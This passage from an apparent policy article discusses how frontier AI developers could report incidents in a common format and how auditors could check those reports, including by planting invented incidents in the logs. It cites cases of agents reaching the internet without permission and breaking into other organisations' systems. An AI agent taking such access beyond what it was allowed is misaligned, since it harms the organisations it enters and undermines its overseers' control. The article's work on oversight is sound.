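| --- | --- | --- |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Planned, with no announced launch |
| White House accord | SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic | Signed in September, with the first controls still to come |
| Scale for rating jailbreaks | Frontier Model Forum | Draft open for comments |
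| Access for four outside evaluators | OpenAI | Agreed |

The accord overlaps most with the planned body. The accord calls for internal checks, outside auditors and a committee of each company's board. According to Reuters, the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They will therefore probably choose auditors before there are agreed qualifications for them.

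### Would common formats and auditors help?

Developers can't easily compare incidents if they count different things. Suppose two developers each have 100 events in which an agent used the internet without permission, and in ten of these the agent entered another organisation's system. If one developer reports all 100 and the other reports only those ten, the second looks ten times safer. Airlines had this problem when they put similar events into different categories. A common definition would solve the problem with little effort and without revealing any secrets.

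A shared form could also help with antitrust law, because it would have no space for release dates or prices. The table lists what it might contain.

| Entry | What the receiver learns | What an auditor could check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of runs searched, and how | How common the problem is | The total in the developer's logs |
| What the agent could reach | Whether its own tests have the same weakness | The settings of the test |
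| When the event happened and when staff noticed | How well the monitoring worked | Time stamps and staff messages |
| How serious it was | Whether to act today or next month | A sample of cases, graded again |

A form doesn't stop anyone from leaving out an embarrassing case. An auditor with access to the logs could look for missing cases, but reading a random sample wouldn't be enough. Anthropic found about one break-in per 23,500 runs. At that rate, an auditor would have to read about 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one.

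Testing the developer's own search would be more efficient. The auditor could secretly add 30 invented incidents to the logs and see how many the developer found. If it found 24, its search caught about 80% of them, so a report of six real incidents would suggest a true number of seven or eight. The estimate would be too low if real incidents were harder to spot than invented ones. Rivals would still learn far more from it than from the developer's word, and they wouldn't need to see the logs, because the auditor could report how many runs the developer had searched and how well the search had worked.

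An auditor could confirm that the developer had reported evaluation results for every test on an agreed list and had tested the model it sells. But if all developers use the same tests, they will miss the same problems. A standards body should therefore set a common format for results and let rivals and auditors invent new tests.

The auditors would also need oversight. A developer that chooses and pays its own auditor can replace a strict one with a lenient one, so the body should assign auditors and pay them from a common fund. An auditor with several rival clients would know all their launch plans, and if it passed those plans between clients, a court might treat the clients as if they had agreed directly. A mistake by a shared contractor can also affect several developers at once, as Irregular's customers discovered. Changing each developer's auditor every two or three years would make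 such mistakes easier to catch, though each change would give another firm access to the developer's secrets.
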